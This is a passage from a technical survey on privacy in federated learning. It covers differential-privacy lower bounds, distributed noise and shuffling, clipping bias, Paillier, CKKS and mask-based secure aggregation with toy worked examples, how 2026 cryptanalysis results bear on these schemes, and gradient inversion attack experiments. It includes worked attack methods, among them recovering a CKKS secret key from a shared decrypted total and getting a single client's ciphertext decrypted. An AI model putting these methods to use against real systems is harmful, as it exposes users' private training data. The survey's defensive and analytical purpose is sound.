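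The proof starts from two populations of clients that a statistician wants to tell apart. A locally private message must look nearly the same whatever the client's data is, so messages from the two populations must also look nearly the same. Duchi and colleagues showed that the statistical distance between them shrinks by a factor that depends on (e^ε − 1)², which is about ε² when ε is small. Together, the n messages carry information in proportion to nε², which the server has to divide among the d coordinates it estimates.

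Not every mechanism reaches this floor. Laplace noise, the textbook method for a pure guarantee, gives an error that grows with d² instead of d. When Duchi and colleagues estimated the proportions of people who used various drugs, their best mechanism had about a fifth of the squared error of Laplace noise. The floor applies even when the answer is very simple. If the average differs from zero in only one unknown coordinate, the error still grows with d, whereas without privacy a statistician could find that coordinate even if d were exponentially larger than n.

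These results did not fully cover federated learning. The bound for vectors assumes that clients answer independently, whereas in training each update depends on a model built from earlier updates. The matching results also concern budgets of about 1 or less, and developers often use larger ones. *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) removed both restrictions by showing that estimating from private messages is equivalent to estimating from messages of limited length. Its bounds hold for any amount of interaction between clients and server, for every ε, and for the weaker kinds of guarantee that Gaussian noise provides. For updates of length 1, the squared error is of the order of d / (n · min{ε, ε²}). Above ε = 1, the error therefore falls only in proportion to 1/ε, and ε has to be about as large as d before local privacy adds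 little error.

*Amplification by Shuffling* (2018) proves that, for a range of problems, if every centrally private method has an error of at least a/ε, then every locally private method has an error of at least about a√n/ε.

All of these are worst-case bounds, and real gradients might be easier to estimate than the worst case. Duchi and colleagues proved the same loss of effective clients for logistic regression, a standard classification method, but that is also a worst-case result. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (Bhowmick, Duchi and colleagues, 2018) contains a stronger answer to this objection. A client's message must not reveal whether its update was large or small, so the noise has to be big enough to hide the largest possible update even if nearly all updates are tiny. Under small local budgets, the accuracy loss therefore remains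 large even on easy problems.

### Accepting a large local budget

Bhowmick's group, at Apple, responded by changing what local noise is supposed to prevent. They distinguished a curious insider, such as an employee of the company that trains the model, from a powerful outsider. The insider can see every update but knows little in advance about any particular user, while the outsider sees only the shared model but may already know a lot. They argued that local noise only needs to stop the insider from reconstructing data, which allows a large local ε. The server then adds central noise with a small ε to protect against the outsider.

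Their mechanism, PrivUnit, splits an update into its direction and its length. The client reports a random direction, drawn with probability p from a cap around the true direction and otherwise from the rest of the sphere, and rescales it so that the report is correct on average. To protect the length, the client rounds it to one of a small set of values and sometimes reports a different value from the set. The squared error of the reported direction is proportional to d/ε for budgets between 1 and d, which matches the lower bound. *Optimal Algorithms for Mean Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) proved that PrivUnit has the smallest error of any locally private method whose reports are correct on average, so better noise of this kind could improve accuracy very little.

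Even with a large privacy budget, a client reveals little about the direction of its update. One experiment, on a network of 3.3 million parameters, used ε = 500 for the direction. At that setting a client draws its report from all directions within about 89 degrees of the true one, so most reports are nearly perpendicular to it. The server can learn from them only by averaging many.

Bhowmick and colleagues bounded the insider's chance of success with the same e^ε factor that later work on reconstruction robustness uses. For example, an attacker might want a coarse version of a small colour photograph, with 384 numbers instead of 3,072, and consider every coarse picture of the same overall brightness equally likely. If success means getting within distance 1, where blind guesses typically miss by about 1.4, their bound on the chance of success is e^(ε − 55). This is about one in 10¹¹ at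 ε = 30, and above ε = 55 there is no guarantee.

The accuracy results required budgets well above that. In a simulated logistic regression with 500 parameters and 100,000 samples, the model did no better than random guessing until ε reached about 62, an eighth of the number of parameters. The neural network experiments used budgets from 50 to 5,000. A budget of that size covers all the images a client holds, so the guarantee may still be meaningful for the whole collection, but it provides no assurance against the reconstruction of a coarse copy of a single image.

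The assumption that the insider knows little is also weaker for text, because some words are much more common than others. For text, the group recommended that a phone take part only after its owner has typed enough different words, and that ε be a small fraction of that number. Later designs such as *sqSGD* (2022) use the same approach, with ε just small enough to block reconstruction.

### Splitting the noise among the clients

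Distributed noise, in which each client adds a small share of the noise before encrypting its update, can match the accuracy of central noise. Each share has standard deviation σC/√n. The n variances of σ²C²/n add up to σ²C², so the decrypted sum contains as much noise as a trusted server would have added. In the example, each of the 10,000 clients adds noise with standard deviation 0.04 to each coordinate, and the noise vector in the average has length 0.4, compared with 40 under local noise.

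A client's share of the noise gives it almost no formal protection if someone separates its update from the sum. Alone, that share amounts to a noise multiplier of 0.04, which corresponds to an ε of at least several hundred. Two clipped updates can be up to 2 apart, and the noise along the line between them is only 0.04, so an attacker choosing between two such candidates would almost never pick the wrong one. An attacker with no candidates has a harder task, because the million small errors add up to a vector 40 times longer than the update. The formal protection therefore depends on the encrypted sum, which some attacks try to get around by isolating one client's contribution.

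The scheme also depends on other clients adding their shares. If the guarantee must hold when only h of the n clients are honest, each has to add σC/√h, and the noise in the average becomes

σC / √(nh).

This is central noise when h = n and local noise when h = 1. In the example, relying on only 100 honest clients out of 10,000 gives a noise vector of length 4, which is ten times the length under central noise and a tenth of the length under local noise.

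Ordinary Gaussian noise is continuous, but secure aggregation works on whole numbers and wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) solved this problem in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. The client clips its update and applies a random rotation known to everyone, which spreads the update's length evenly over the coordinates so that none is likely to wrap around. It then scales the numbers up and rounds them at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise. Finally, it adds noise from a discrete Gaussian, a bell curve that takes only whole-number values. The server receives the sum and undoes the scaling and rotation.

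The sum of several discrete Gaussians is not itself a discrete Gaussian, which earlier designs had overlooked. Kairouz and colleagues proved that the difference is negligible. With a variance of 3 per client, the probabilities for the sum of two clients' noise differ from those of a true discrete Gaussian by less than one part in 10¹². The squared error of the whole mechanism matches that of central noise up to a constant factor, and in their experiments fewer than 16 bits per number were enough to come close to central noise. An older design, cpSGD, used binomial noise, which also takes whole-number values. Its privacy loss is occasionally unlimited, so it is hard to calculate a tight total over many rounds. In another design, all clients generated the same noise from a shared secret, so one curious client could recompute the noise and subtract it.

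Kairouz and colleagues assume that secure aggregation reveals only the sum. Their proof of privacy against the server relies on that assumption, and it counts noise only from clients that can be trusted to add it.

### Shuffling

Shuffling reduces the noise needed by hiding which client sent each message. Each client randomises its data with a local budget ε₀ and sends the result to a shuffler, a separate service that mixes the messages and removes the senders' identities before forwarding them to the server. The shuffler cannot read the messages, and the server cannot link them to clients unless it cooperates with the shuffler.

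*Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) explains why shuffling strengthens local privacy. A locally private message could have come from almost any data, so with probability e^(−ε₀), where ε₀ is the local budget, another client's message looks exactly as if it had come from the attacker's target or from the alternative the attacker is considering. With 10,000 clients and ε₀ = 1, about 3,700 such clones hide the real message. The budget after shuffling n clients' messages is roughly √(e^ε₀ · ln(1/δ)/n), up to a constant. For 10,000 clients and δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's exact formula turns a local budget of 1 into 0.2, and one of 3.9 into 1.1. Above about 3.9, the formula no longer applies with this many clients because too few clones remain.

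That limit is a problem for model updates, because those with a million coordinates need local budgets in the hundreds. In *Private Vector Mean Estimation in the Shuffle Model*, Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2024) proved that if each client sends one message, the squared error of the sum is at least of the order of d·n^(d/(d+2)). For a million parameters, this is practically the same as d·n, the error of local noise. Shuffling can reach the accuracy of central noise, but each client then has to send about min(nε², d) messages, which is 10,000 in the example at ε = 1.

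The usual formulas need a finite pure ε₀, which Gaussian noise does not have. Takagi and Liew (2026), in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy*, note that more general formulas often show hardly any privacy gain from shuffling at moderate numbers of clients. They replace ε₀ with a single number calculated from the noise distribution and find that shuffling Gaussian noise improves privacy. This gives a better account of the noise that clients add, but it does not remove the lower bound for one message per client.

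### The error that clipping adds

The goal is to estimate the average of the original updates, but the calculations so far use the average of the clipped updates as the target. These averages can differ. Adding clients reduces the noise but does not remove this difference.

With one client, clipping shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so the model takes smaller steps in the right direction. *Clip21* (2023) notes that in this case plain clipped training converges at the same rate as training without clipping. With several clients, clipping shortens some updates more than others, so their average can point in a different direction.

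For example, suppose three clients are fitting a single number. The best value is 0 for two of them and 9 for the third, and each client's gradient is the current model minus its own best value. The best compromise is the average, 3. With C = 1, the gradients at 3 are clipped from 3, 3 and −6 to 1, 1 and −1, so the server moves the model down. It stops at 0.5, where the gradients of 0.5, 0.5 and −8.5 are clipped to 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which sum to zero. The client with unusual data has lost most of its influence, and adding more clients in the same proportions would not change this.

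Clients cannot correct the problem themselves because they clip without seeing the overall gradient, as *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) points out. *Double Momentum and Error Feedback for Clipping with Fast Rates* (2025) cites earlier proofs that plain clipped training can fail to converge when clients' data differ, even without noise. A related method rescales every update to the same length instead of only shortening the long ones. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two clients' rescaled gradients cancel exactly, so the model never changes.

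Private training often works despite the bias from clipping, and several groups have studied why. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) showed that the bias depends on how far the distribution of gradients is from symmetric. In a symmetric distribution, long gradients on opposite sides lose about the same amount, so the errors largely cancel. The gradients measured in the paper during private training were close to symmetric. For federated learning, *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) links the bias to how much the clients' updates differ, and clipping does little harm when they are similar. Neither condition is guaranteed for a hospital with unusual patients. Many of the proofs that private federated training converges don't account for the bias, because they assume that gradients have a limited length or that the clipping threshold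 C is too large for clipping to have any effect.

Newer methods try to correct the bias. In the 2025 paper's method, each client tracks what clipping has removed and feeds it back in later rounds, and both the clients and the server average over time to reduce the noise.

Lowering the clipping limit C reduces the noise, which is proportional to C, but distorts more updates. Local noise is √n times larger than central noise at the same C, so its users have more reason to choose a low limit. Lowering C stops helping once every update is longer than C, because any further reduction shrinks the clipped updates and the noise by the same factor.

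## What the proofs say about encrypted aggregation

Encrypted aggregation hides each client's update without adding noise for privacy, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that local and central noise cause. But its proofs assume that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, in a reasonable time. A mathematical advance can therefore expose updates that clients sent years earlier, if someone kept the encrypted copies. Differential privacy holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

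### Adding numbers under Paillier encryption

In 1999 Pascal Paillier published an encryption scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers, or ciphertexts, adds the numbers inside them. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Federal Learning of Computer Vision Models on Edge Devices* (Harenčák, Gajdošech and Madaras, 2026) gives its formulas. Whoever sets up the system picks two large primes, a and b, and publishes their product N, which anyone can use to encrypt. The secret key, φ(N) = (a − 1)(b − 1), is easy to calculate from the primes, but nobody knows a practical way to find it from N alone.

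To encrypt a whole number m, a client draws a random number r that shares no factor with N and computes

c = (1 + N)^m · r^N mod N²,

where "mod N²" means taking the remainder after dividing by N². With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15, N² is 225 and φ(N) is 8. One client encrypts 3 and another encrypts 4:

| | First client | Second client |
|---|---|---|
| Message m | 3 | 4 |
| Random number r | 2 | 7 |
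| 16^m mod 225 | 46 | 61 |
| r^15 mod 225 | 143 | 118 |
| Ciphertext | 53 | 223 |

The server multiplies 53 by 223 and gets 11,819, which leaves a remainder of 119 when divided by 225. The exponents of 16 add up to 7, so 119 is a valid encryption of 7, with 2 × 7 = 14 as its random number.

The key holder decrypts 119 by raising it to the power φ(N), and 119⁸ mod 225 is 166. This removes the random part, because r raised to the power N · φ(N) is always 1 mod 225. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 15 gives 11, which is 7 × 8 mod 15. To undo the multiplication by 8, the key holder multiplies by 2, since 8 × 2 mod 15 is 1. This gives 22, and 22 mod 15 is 7.

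The random number r stops the server from using the public N to encrypt every plausible value and look for a match, because it gives each message many possible ciphertexts. A client that encrypts 3 with r = 7, for example, sends 28 instead of 53. The server can also multiply an encrypted number by a known one, which it needs to do for a weighted average. Squaring the ciphertext 53 gives 109 mod 225, which decrypts to 6, twice the original 3.

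Gradients are small fractions, so clients first multiply them by a fixed factor and round, which is called fixed-point encoding. Many gradients are negative, and clients represent negative numbers by the top half of the range, so −2 becomes 13 when N is 15. Totals outside the range wrap around, so 8 + 9 becomes 2. This hardly matters with a real key of 2,048 bits, since N has more than 600 digits.

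### Packing many numbers with CKKS

Paillier encrypts one number at a time, and models have millions of parameters. CKKS, named after its designers Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, encrypts thousands of fractions in one ciphertext. Each client multiplies its numbers by a scaling factor, such as 2⁴⁰, rounds them and encodes them together as a polynomial. A polynomial with 8,192 coefficients holds 4,096 numbers. The secret key is also a polynomial, with small coefficients.

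The arithmetic is easier to follow with single whole numbers in place of polynomials. Suppose all calculations are modulo 100,000, the secret key s is 12 and the scaling factor is 10,000. Two clients want to add 0.10 and 0.24. Each multiplies its value by the scaling factor to get m, draws a random number a and a small random error e, computes b = m + e − a·s, and sends the pair (a, b).

| | Scaled message m | a | e | b |
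|---|---|---|---|---|
| First client | 1,000 | 34,567 | 2 | 86,198 |
| Second client | 2,400 | 71,203 | −3 | 47,961 |
| Server's sum | | 5,770 | | 34,159 |

The key holder computes b + a·s for the sum, which is 34,159 + 69,240 = 103,399, or 3,399 modulo 100,000. Dividing by the scaling factor gives 0.3399 instead of 0.34, because the two errors add up to −1.

Without the errors, anyone who knew a few of the messages could find s by solving simple equations. With thousands of unknown coefficients and a small error in every equation, finding s becomes Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors), a problem about regular grids of points called lattices. In the toy example, clients encrypt with s itself, but real CKKS also has a public key, so clients can encrypt without being able to decrypt.

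CKKS can multiply encrypted numbers as well as add them, which makes it possible to keep a model encrypted throughout training. Harenčák and colleagues point out that every operation adds to the error, and that multiplication adds the most. Federated averaging needs little more than addition.

### Masks that cancel

Clients can get the same total without homomorphic encryption. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, had each pair of clients agree on a random number, the mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold 3, 4 and 5 and work modulo 100:

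| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +61 (with B), +27 (with C) | 91 |
| B | 4 | −61 (with A), +88 (with C) | 31 |
| C | 5 | −27 (with A), −88 (with B) | 90 |

The messages add up to 212, or 12 modulo 100, which is the correct total. Each message alone is consistent with any private number, because some choice of masks would produce that message. A mask needs as many entries as the model has parameters, so in practice each pair of participants agrees only on a short secret and expands it into a mask with a random-number generator.

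Phones often disconnect halfway through a round. If B's message never arrives, the masks that A and C share with B don't cancel, and the server gets 81 instead of 8. To prepare for this, clients split their secrets into shares and give one to each of the others, so that a large enough group can rebuild B's masks and the server can remove them. But if B's message was only late, the server could now read it. Each client therefore also adds a personal mask. For every client, the group helps the server rebuild either the pairwise masks or the personal one, but never both.

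With masking, the server always sees the total, unlike in most systems that use homomorphic encryption. But masking has no long-lived secret key whose theft would expose every past round.

### What the guarantee covers

Cryptographers define the security of encryption with a game. The attacker picks two updates of the same length, a client encrypts one at random, and the attacker guesses which. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power is right noticeably more than half the time. To prove this, cryptographers show how to turn any successful attacker into a program that solves the underlying mathematical problem, which is Ring-LWE for CKKS and recognising N-th powers modulo N² for Paillier. Anyone who can factor N can recognise them, although nobody has proved that factoring is the only way.

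Security in this game rules out gradient reconstruction from ciphertexts. If some method recovered a client's photograph from an encrypted update more often than a blind guess would, an attacker could compute updates from two different photographs, submit both to the game, run the method on the ciphertext and see which photograph it recovered. The attacker would then win more than half the time, which the proof excludes beyond a negligible margin. In terms of reconstruction robustness, the limit on success stays at κ, the chance of a blind guess, plus a negligible amount, whereas under local noise it rises with ε.

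The argument holds however the update was computed. A malicious server learns nothing more from the ciphertexts by rigging the model to make updates more revealing, and larger images or smaller batches don't help it either.

How small "negligible" is depends on the key. Harenčák and colleagues define n bits of security to mean that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, and they report that standards bodies recommend a minimum of 112 to 128 bits. At 112 bits, a billion machines each performing a billion operations a second would need more than 150 million years to carry out that attack.

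The proof for masking shows that a program given only the total could produce messages that look just like the ones the server receives, so those messages contain no usable information beyond the total.

### What the guarantee leaves out

None of these proofs covers what the total itself reveals. A client can subtract its own update from the total, and an attacker who controls several clients can subtract all of theirs, so the protection depends on how many honest clients remain in the sum. If a malicious server can obtain the decrypted total, it can fill a round with fake clients and one real one and recover the real client's update, whatever the encryption.

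An exact total also has no finite privacy budget, because the informed attacker from the proofs about noise could calculate the missing record's gradient exactly. Real attackers know much less, and the other clients' updates act somewhat like noise. In *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derived an upper limit on the information a total reveals about one client, which is inversely proportional to the number of clients. Their result requires the other clients' updates to be unpredictable enough, and it limits the average information revealed, not the worst case for one person. Researchers have reconstructed examples from decrypted totals in experiments, and encryption does not protect the final model once it is decrypted.

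Some information is never encrypted. The server sees which clients take part, and if it weights the average itself, it must also know how many examples each client has. *Exploring Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy Techniques towards Secure Federated Learning Paradigm* lists an earlier scheme, from 2022, that hides these counts too, through extra encrypted exchanges between clients. Selective encryption encrypts only part of each update, and the proof does not cover the rest.

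The game also assumes that the attacker can't get ciphertexts of its choice decrypted. Homomorphic encryption is vulnerable here because anyone can alter a ciphertext and still have a valid one. Suppose a malicious server wants to read the first client's ciphertext, 53. It multiplies 53 by 143, an encryption of zero, and gets 154, which encrypts the same message. If it sends 154 as the round's total, the key holder can't tell that it isn't the total, decrypts it and returns 3. The key holder can prevent this by checking signed copies of all the clients' ciphertexts and computing the sum itself, which takes as much work as the server does. In a similar attack, the server gives clients conflicting accounts of who dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues dealt with this by adding a step in which the clients sign and compare the list.

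### Who holds the key

In 2017 Phong and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, one secret key that all clients share. Any client that obtains another client's ciphertext can decrypt it, so a server that cooperates with a single client can read every update. This may be acceptable for five hospitals bound by a contract, but in a network of phones the server's operator could register its own phone and receive the key.

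A threshold key avoids this by splitting the secret among the clients, so that at least t of them must cooperate to decrypt. In the Paillier example, the key holder's two steps, raising to the power 8 and multiplying by 2, are equivalent to raising the ciphertext to the power 16, subtracting 1 and dividing by 15. The exponent 16 can be split between two clients, with one holding 5 and the other 11, so that neither has all of it. The first computes 119⁵ mod 225 = 149 and the second 119¹¹ mod 225 = 194. The server multiplies the two results modulo 225, which gives 106, and (106 − 1) / 15 = 7. Real systems draw the shares at random from a much larger range, so that one share reveals nothing about the others.

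Raising t, the number of shares needed for decryption, makes collusion harder but lets fewer hospitals be offline. With ten hospitals and t set to six, up to four can be offline, and the server would need six hospitals to collude with it to decrypt an individual update. Requiring all ten gives more protection, but then one failed connection stops the round.

Another option is for a separate organisation to create the keys and decrypt the totals without ever receiving individual updates. This works as long as that organisation doesn't cooperate with the server. *Exploring Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy Techniques towards Secure Federated Learning Paradigm* also lists a related design from 2021 that needs no homomorphic encryption. Clients split each update into two random-looking halves and send one to each of two servers, which would have to collude to reconstruct the update.

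| Arrangement | Who can read the total | Who could together read one client's update | If clients go offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all clients | Every client | The server and any one client | Decryption still works |
| Threshold key | Whoever collects t partial decryptions | The server and t clients | Decryption fails if fewer than t remain |
| Separate key holder | The key holder | The server and the key holder | Decryption still works |
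| Masks | The server | The server and enough clients to rebuild the masks | The remaining clients rebuild the missing masks |

### How shared CKKS results can reveal the key

*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that the ordinary security game is not enough for CKKS, although cryptographers had assumed for several years that it was. The attacker in that game never sees a decrypted result, but in practice key holders often share results, and a CKKS result includes the leftover error.

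The toy example shows why that is dangerous. The server holds the summed ciphertext, with a = 5,770 and b = 34,159. If someone sends it the decrypted total, 3,399, it can solve 34,159 + 5,770 · s = 3,399 modulo 100,000. This gives 5,770 · s = 69,240, so s is 12. The server can then decrypt the first client's message by computing 86,198 + 12 × 34,567, which is 1,002 modulo 100,000. That represents 0.1002, close to the 0.10 the client sent.

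With real polynomials the server has to solve thousands of equations instead of one, which is easy for a computer once the errors are known. Li and Micciancio recovered complete keys from four major open-source libraries in modest running times, including when the calculation was an average. The attacker only has to be honest-but-curious. In federated learning the risk arises whenever the server has both the encrypted total and the exact decrypted total, for instance because clients send the decrypted total back so the server can test the model. With one long-lived key, a single decrypted total could expose every update from every round. Paillier doesn't have this weakness, because its decrypted total is exact and contains no information about the key.

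The key holder can fix this by adding fresh random noise to a result before sharing it, which hides the leftover error. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell (2022) proved that a specified amount of Gaussian noise is sufficient and that much less would not be. The proof uses the mathematics of differential privacy, but the noise hides the key and gives no meaningful protection to training records. Clients can use a larger scaling factor so that the noise affects only digits too small to matter for the model.

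Not every library adds this noise. Microsoft's SEAL doesn't, and Microsoft advises its users to treat decrypted CKKS results as private to the key holder. TenSEAL, which Harenčák's group used for CKKS, is built on SEAL, and so is the encryption in FLARE, NVIDIA's software for federated learning. Developers who use either and want the server to see the total have to add the noise themselves. Threshold versions of CKKS need similar noise in each client's partial decryption.

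### Why accuracy hardly changes

Without privacy noise, the only changes to the average come from rounding and, with CKKS, from small errors in the encryption. Take the example from the proofs about noise, with a million parameters and 10,000 clients. If each client rounds its numbers to 16 binary places, the rounding errors are independent and mostly cancel, which leaves an error vector with a length of about 0.00004, compared with 0.4 for the noise vector under central noise and 40 under local noise. Even if all the rounding errors pointed the same way, the length would be less than 0.008. For CKKS, Harenčák and colleagues found that the error from additions was insignificant.

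Encryption also needs no clipping for privacy, so it avoids the bias that clipping introduces when clients' data differ. But masking systems usually limit the size of each number, because they use a small range to save bandwidth, and a total that exceeds the range wraps around to a badly wrong value.

With encrypted aggregation, the server can only add the clients' updates. Defences against faulty or malicious clients often compare updates, discard outliers or take a median, and these operations are slow or impossible when the server can't read the individual updates.

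The main drawback of encrypted aggregation is the extra time and bandwidth it needs. A Paillier ciphertext has twice as many bits as the key, so with a 2,048-bit key each 32-bit number becomes 4,096 bits, an expansion of 128 times. Packing several numbers into one ciphertext reduces this. If clients shorten their numbers to 16 bits and leave 14 bits of room for carrying when up to 10,000 clients add theirs, 68 numbers fit into one ciphertext, which works out to about 60 bits per number. BatchCrypt, a 2020 system, works in roughly this way. A CKKS ciphertext with 8,192 coefficients and a 218-bit modulus takes up 872 bits per number, about 27 times the original. Masking adds much less data. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated an expansion of 1.73 times for 1,024 clients that each send about a million 16-bit numbers. Paillier is also slow. Harenčák's group needed over two hours to encrypt 100,000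 parameters with it, while CKKS took seconds.

### What the 2026 announcements mean for Paillier

Anyone who factors N can compute φ(N) and decrypt everything clients ever encrypted under that key. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. RSA is an older encryption and signature system whose public key also contains a product of two primes. The factoring result affects Paillier too, but the forgery result doesn't, because federated systems use Paillier to encrypt, not to sign.

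Keys of 1,024 bits were already weak. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), factoring one would cost about $30 million in computing. In September 2026 a team at the company Cognition used its AI coding system to factor RSA-260, a 260-digit number, for roughly $400,000, and another team factored an 896-bit number about two weeks later. Both used the standard factoring method, the number field sieve, and the AI's contribution was engineering. By that paper's estimate, a 2,048-bit key is still about 10¹¹ times beyond the reach of ordinary computers.

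Version 1 of FATE, an open-source federated learning platform started by the Chinese bank WeBank, used 1,024-bit Paillier keys by default. Harenčák and colleagues give 2,048 bits, which corresponds to 112 bits of security, as the minimum for practical use. Anyone who ran a project with 1,024-bit keys should assume that a well-funded attacker with a copy of the traffic could read each client's updates, even if the project ended years ago.

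A large enough quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, so longer keys offer little protection against one. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 2,400 error-corrected qubits and under a billion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation.

The implications of the announcement on 5 December are less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries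 affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The National Security Agency had not specified which, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

The post-quantum standards replace systems that rely on the difficulty of factoring or of computing discrete logarithms, the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, so the weaknesses probably concern one of these. If they concern factoring, they also affect Paillier. Bloomingbit (December 2026), in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...*, relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA, which would mean that factoring a 2,048-bit Paillier key is still infeasible. If the weaknesses concern discrete logarithms, masking is more affected, because pairs of clients usually agree on their secrets through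 an elliptic-curve key exchange. A server that recorded those exchanges and could break them could recompute the pairwise masks and read past updates.

### What they mean for CKKS

The joint announcement is unlikely to affect CKKS, since NIST's main post-quantum standards rest on lattice problems closely related to Ring-LWE. But on 30 November Anthropic had published a separate quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE much faster than expected as the problem grows. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that problems of this kind "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", but saw no imminent danger because the attack needs a quantum computer and has enormous fixed computational overhead.

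In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the cryptography group CIRG gives a similar assessment of the NIST standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for signing. It estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against their smallest versions, vastly more than older attacks need. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up requires polynomials of extremely large degree, while the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024.

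CKKS is more exposed to the attack than those standards. FLARE's default degree is 8,192, and systems that do more than add often use larger ones. The attack's cost also grows steeply with the rank, the number of polynomials in the secret, according to an update by Aaronson quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. ML-KEM has a rank of two to four, whereas CKKS usually has a rank of one. CKKS users gain security mainly by raising the degree, and the new algorithm improves on the older ones most at high degrees. Doubling the degree from 8,192 to 16,384 at the same modulus roughly doubles the bits of security against the older attacks, but adds only about 16% more bits against an attack whose cost grows as n^(log n).

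None of this lets a server read CKKS updates today. CIRG calculated how much computation the attack needs only for the NIST standards, so the amount needed at the sizes CKKS uses is unknown, and the group expects the attack to improve. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers. CIRG mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices, also using ordinary computers, which followed from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. *Homomorphic Encryption Security Standard* (2018) allows a modulus of up to 218 bits at degree 8,192 for 128 bits of security, so FLARE's default of 140 bits leaves a margin. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* gives complete parameter sets for CKKS and related schemes, which developers will have to revisit if the attacks improve.

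Governments now urge a move to the NIST standards, but this would not by itself replace Paillier or CKKS, because ML-KEM cannot add encrypted updates. ML-KEM can replace the key exchange in masking and protect the connection between client and server. CIRG also encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. In federated learning, clients could mask their updates before encrypting them, as in GAIN, a 2023 scheme by Harenčák and colleagues. An attacker who broke the encryption would then find only masked numbers, provided the masks came from a key exchange based on different mathematics.

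## Attack experiments on a single client's update

If clients send their updates without encryption, the server can read each one separately, and only local noise hides the training examples behind an update. Proofs about noise guarantee little at the large privacy budgets many developers use, so the case for local noise at those budgets depends on experiments in which researchers attack an update and see what they recover. Most of these experiments add no noise. They test how serious the threat is without it, which researchers disagree about.

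### Three families of attack

Guo and colleagues, who found federated averaging somewhat resistant, sorted the known attacks into three families. Gradient matching, which they call optimisation-based, needs little more than the model and the update, but its results depend on almost every detail of training, including the number of images in a batch (the group of examples behind one gradient), their resolution and how many share a label. The group derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error. Part of this limit grows with the square root of the number of pixel values to recover, so that part doubles when the batch is four times as large. The proof assumes that the mismatch between gradients has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is not true of real networks, but the experiments showed the same trend. Trained models also leak less than untrained ones, because they produce similar gradients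 for different images.

Generation-based attacks use a network trained to produce realistic images. One version searches for an input to this generator whose output would produce the client's gradient. The resulting images are sharp at any batch size, but they show the same kind of object as the client's images without reproducing them. Versions that recover the actual images need something extra, such as a dataset resembling the client's.

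Analytics-based attacks calculate the input directly by dividing gradients. They can recover very good copies from large batches, but they usually need a malicious server. Guo's group expects clients to notice a tampered model, so it considers gradient matching the most realistic attack, though a weak one. It advises developers to use complicated networks, large batches and several local steps, and to have clients check the models they receive. It concludes that users who follow this advice need not worry about current attacks.

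### Evidence that the threat is small

Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion by varying one condition at a time. They scored reconstructions with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, and counted anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. With four CIFAR-10 images, gradient matching scored 0.02 when the client took one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. When they attacked nine image networks over 100 rounds of training, reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. Against VGG-11, the reconstructions were useless after about 15 rounds.

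Even good reconstructions lost details that matter for privacy. The attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the backgrounds of other photographs but not their numbers or text. A generator trained on ImageNet did much worse on pictures unlike its training data, such as cartoon guitars.

In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi and colleagues tried to rule out a weak attack as the reason for such failures. Many image networks contain BatchNorm layers, which rescale their inputs by the mean and variance of the current batch. Huang's group had found that attackers depend on these values. Clients often share the running averages that these layers keep, and the server knows the old averages because it sent them out. The usual rule keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new batch's value. If a layer's average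 was 2.0 before a single local step and 2.3 after it, the server can calculate that the batch's mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5.0.

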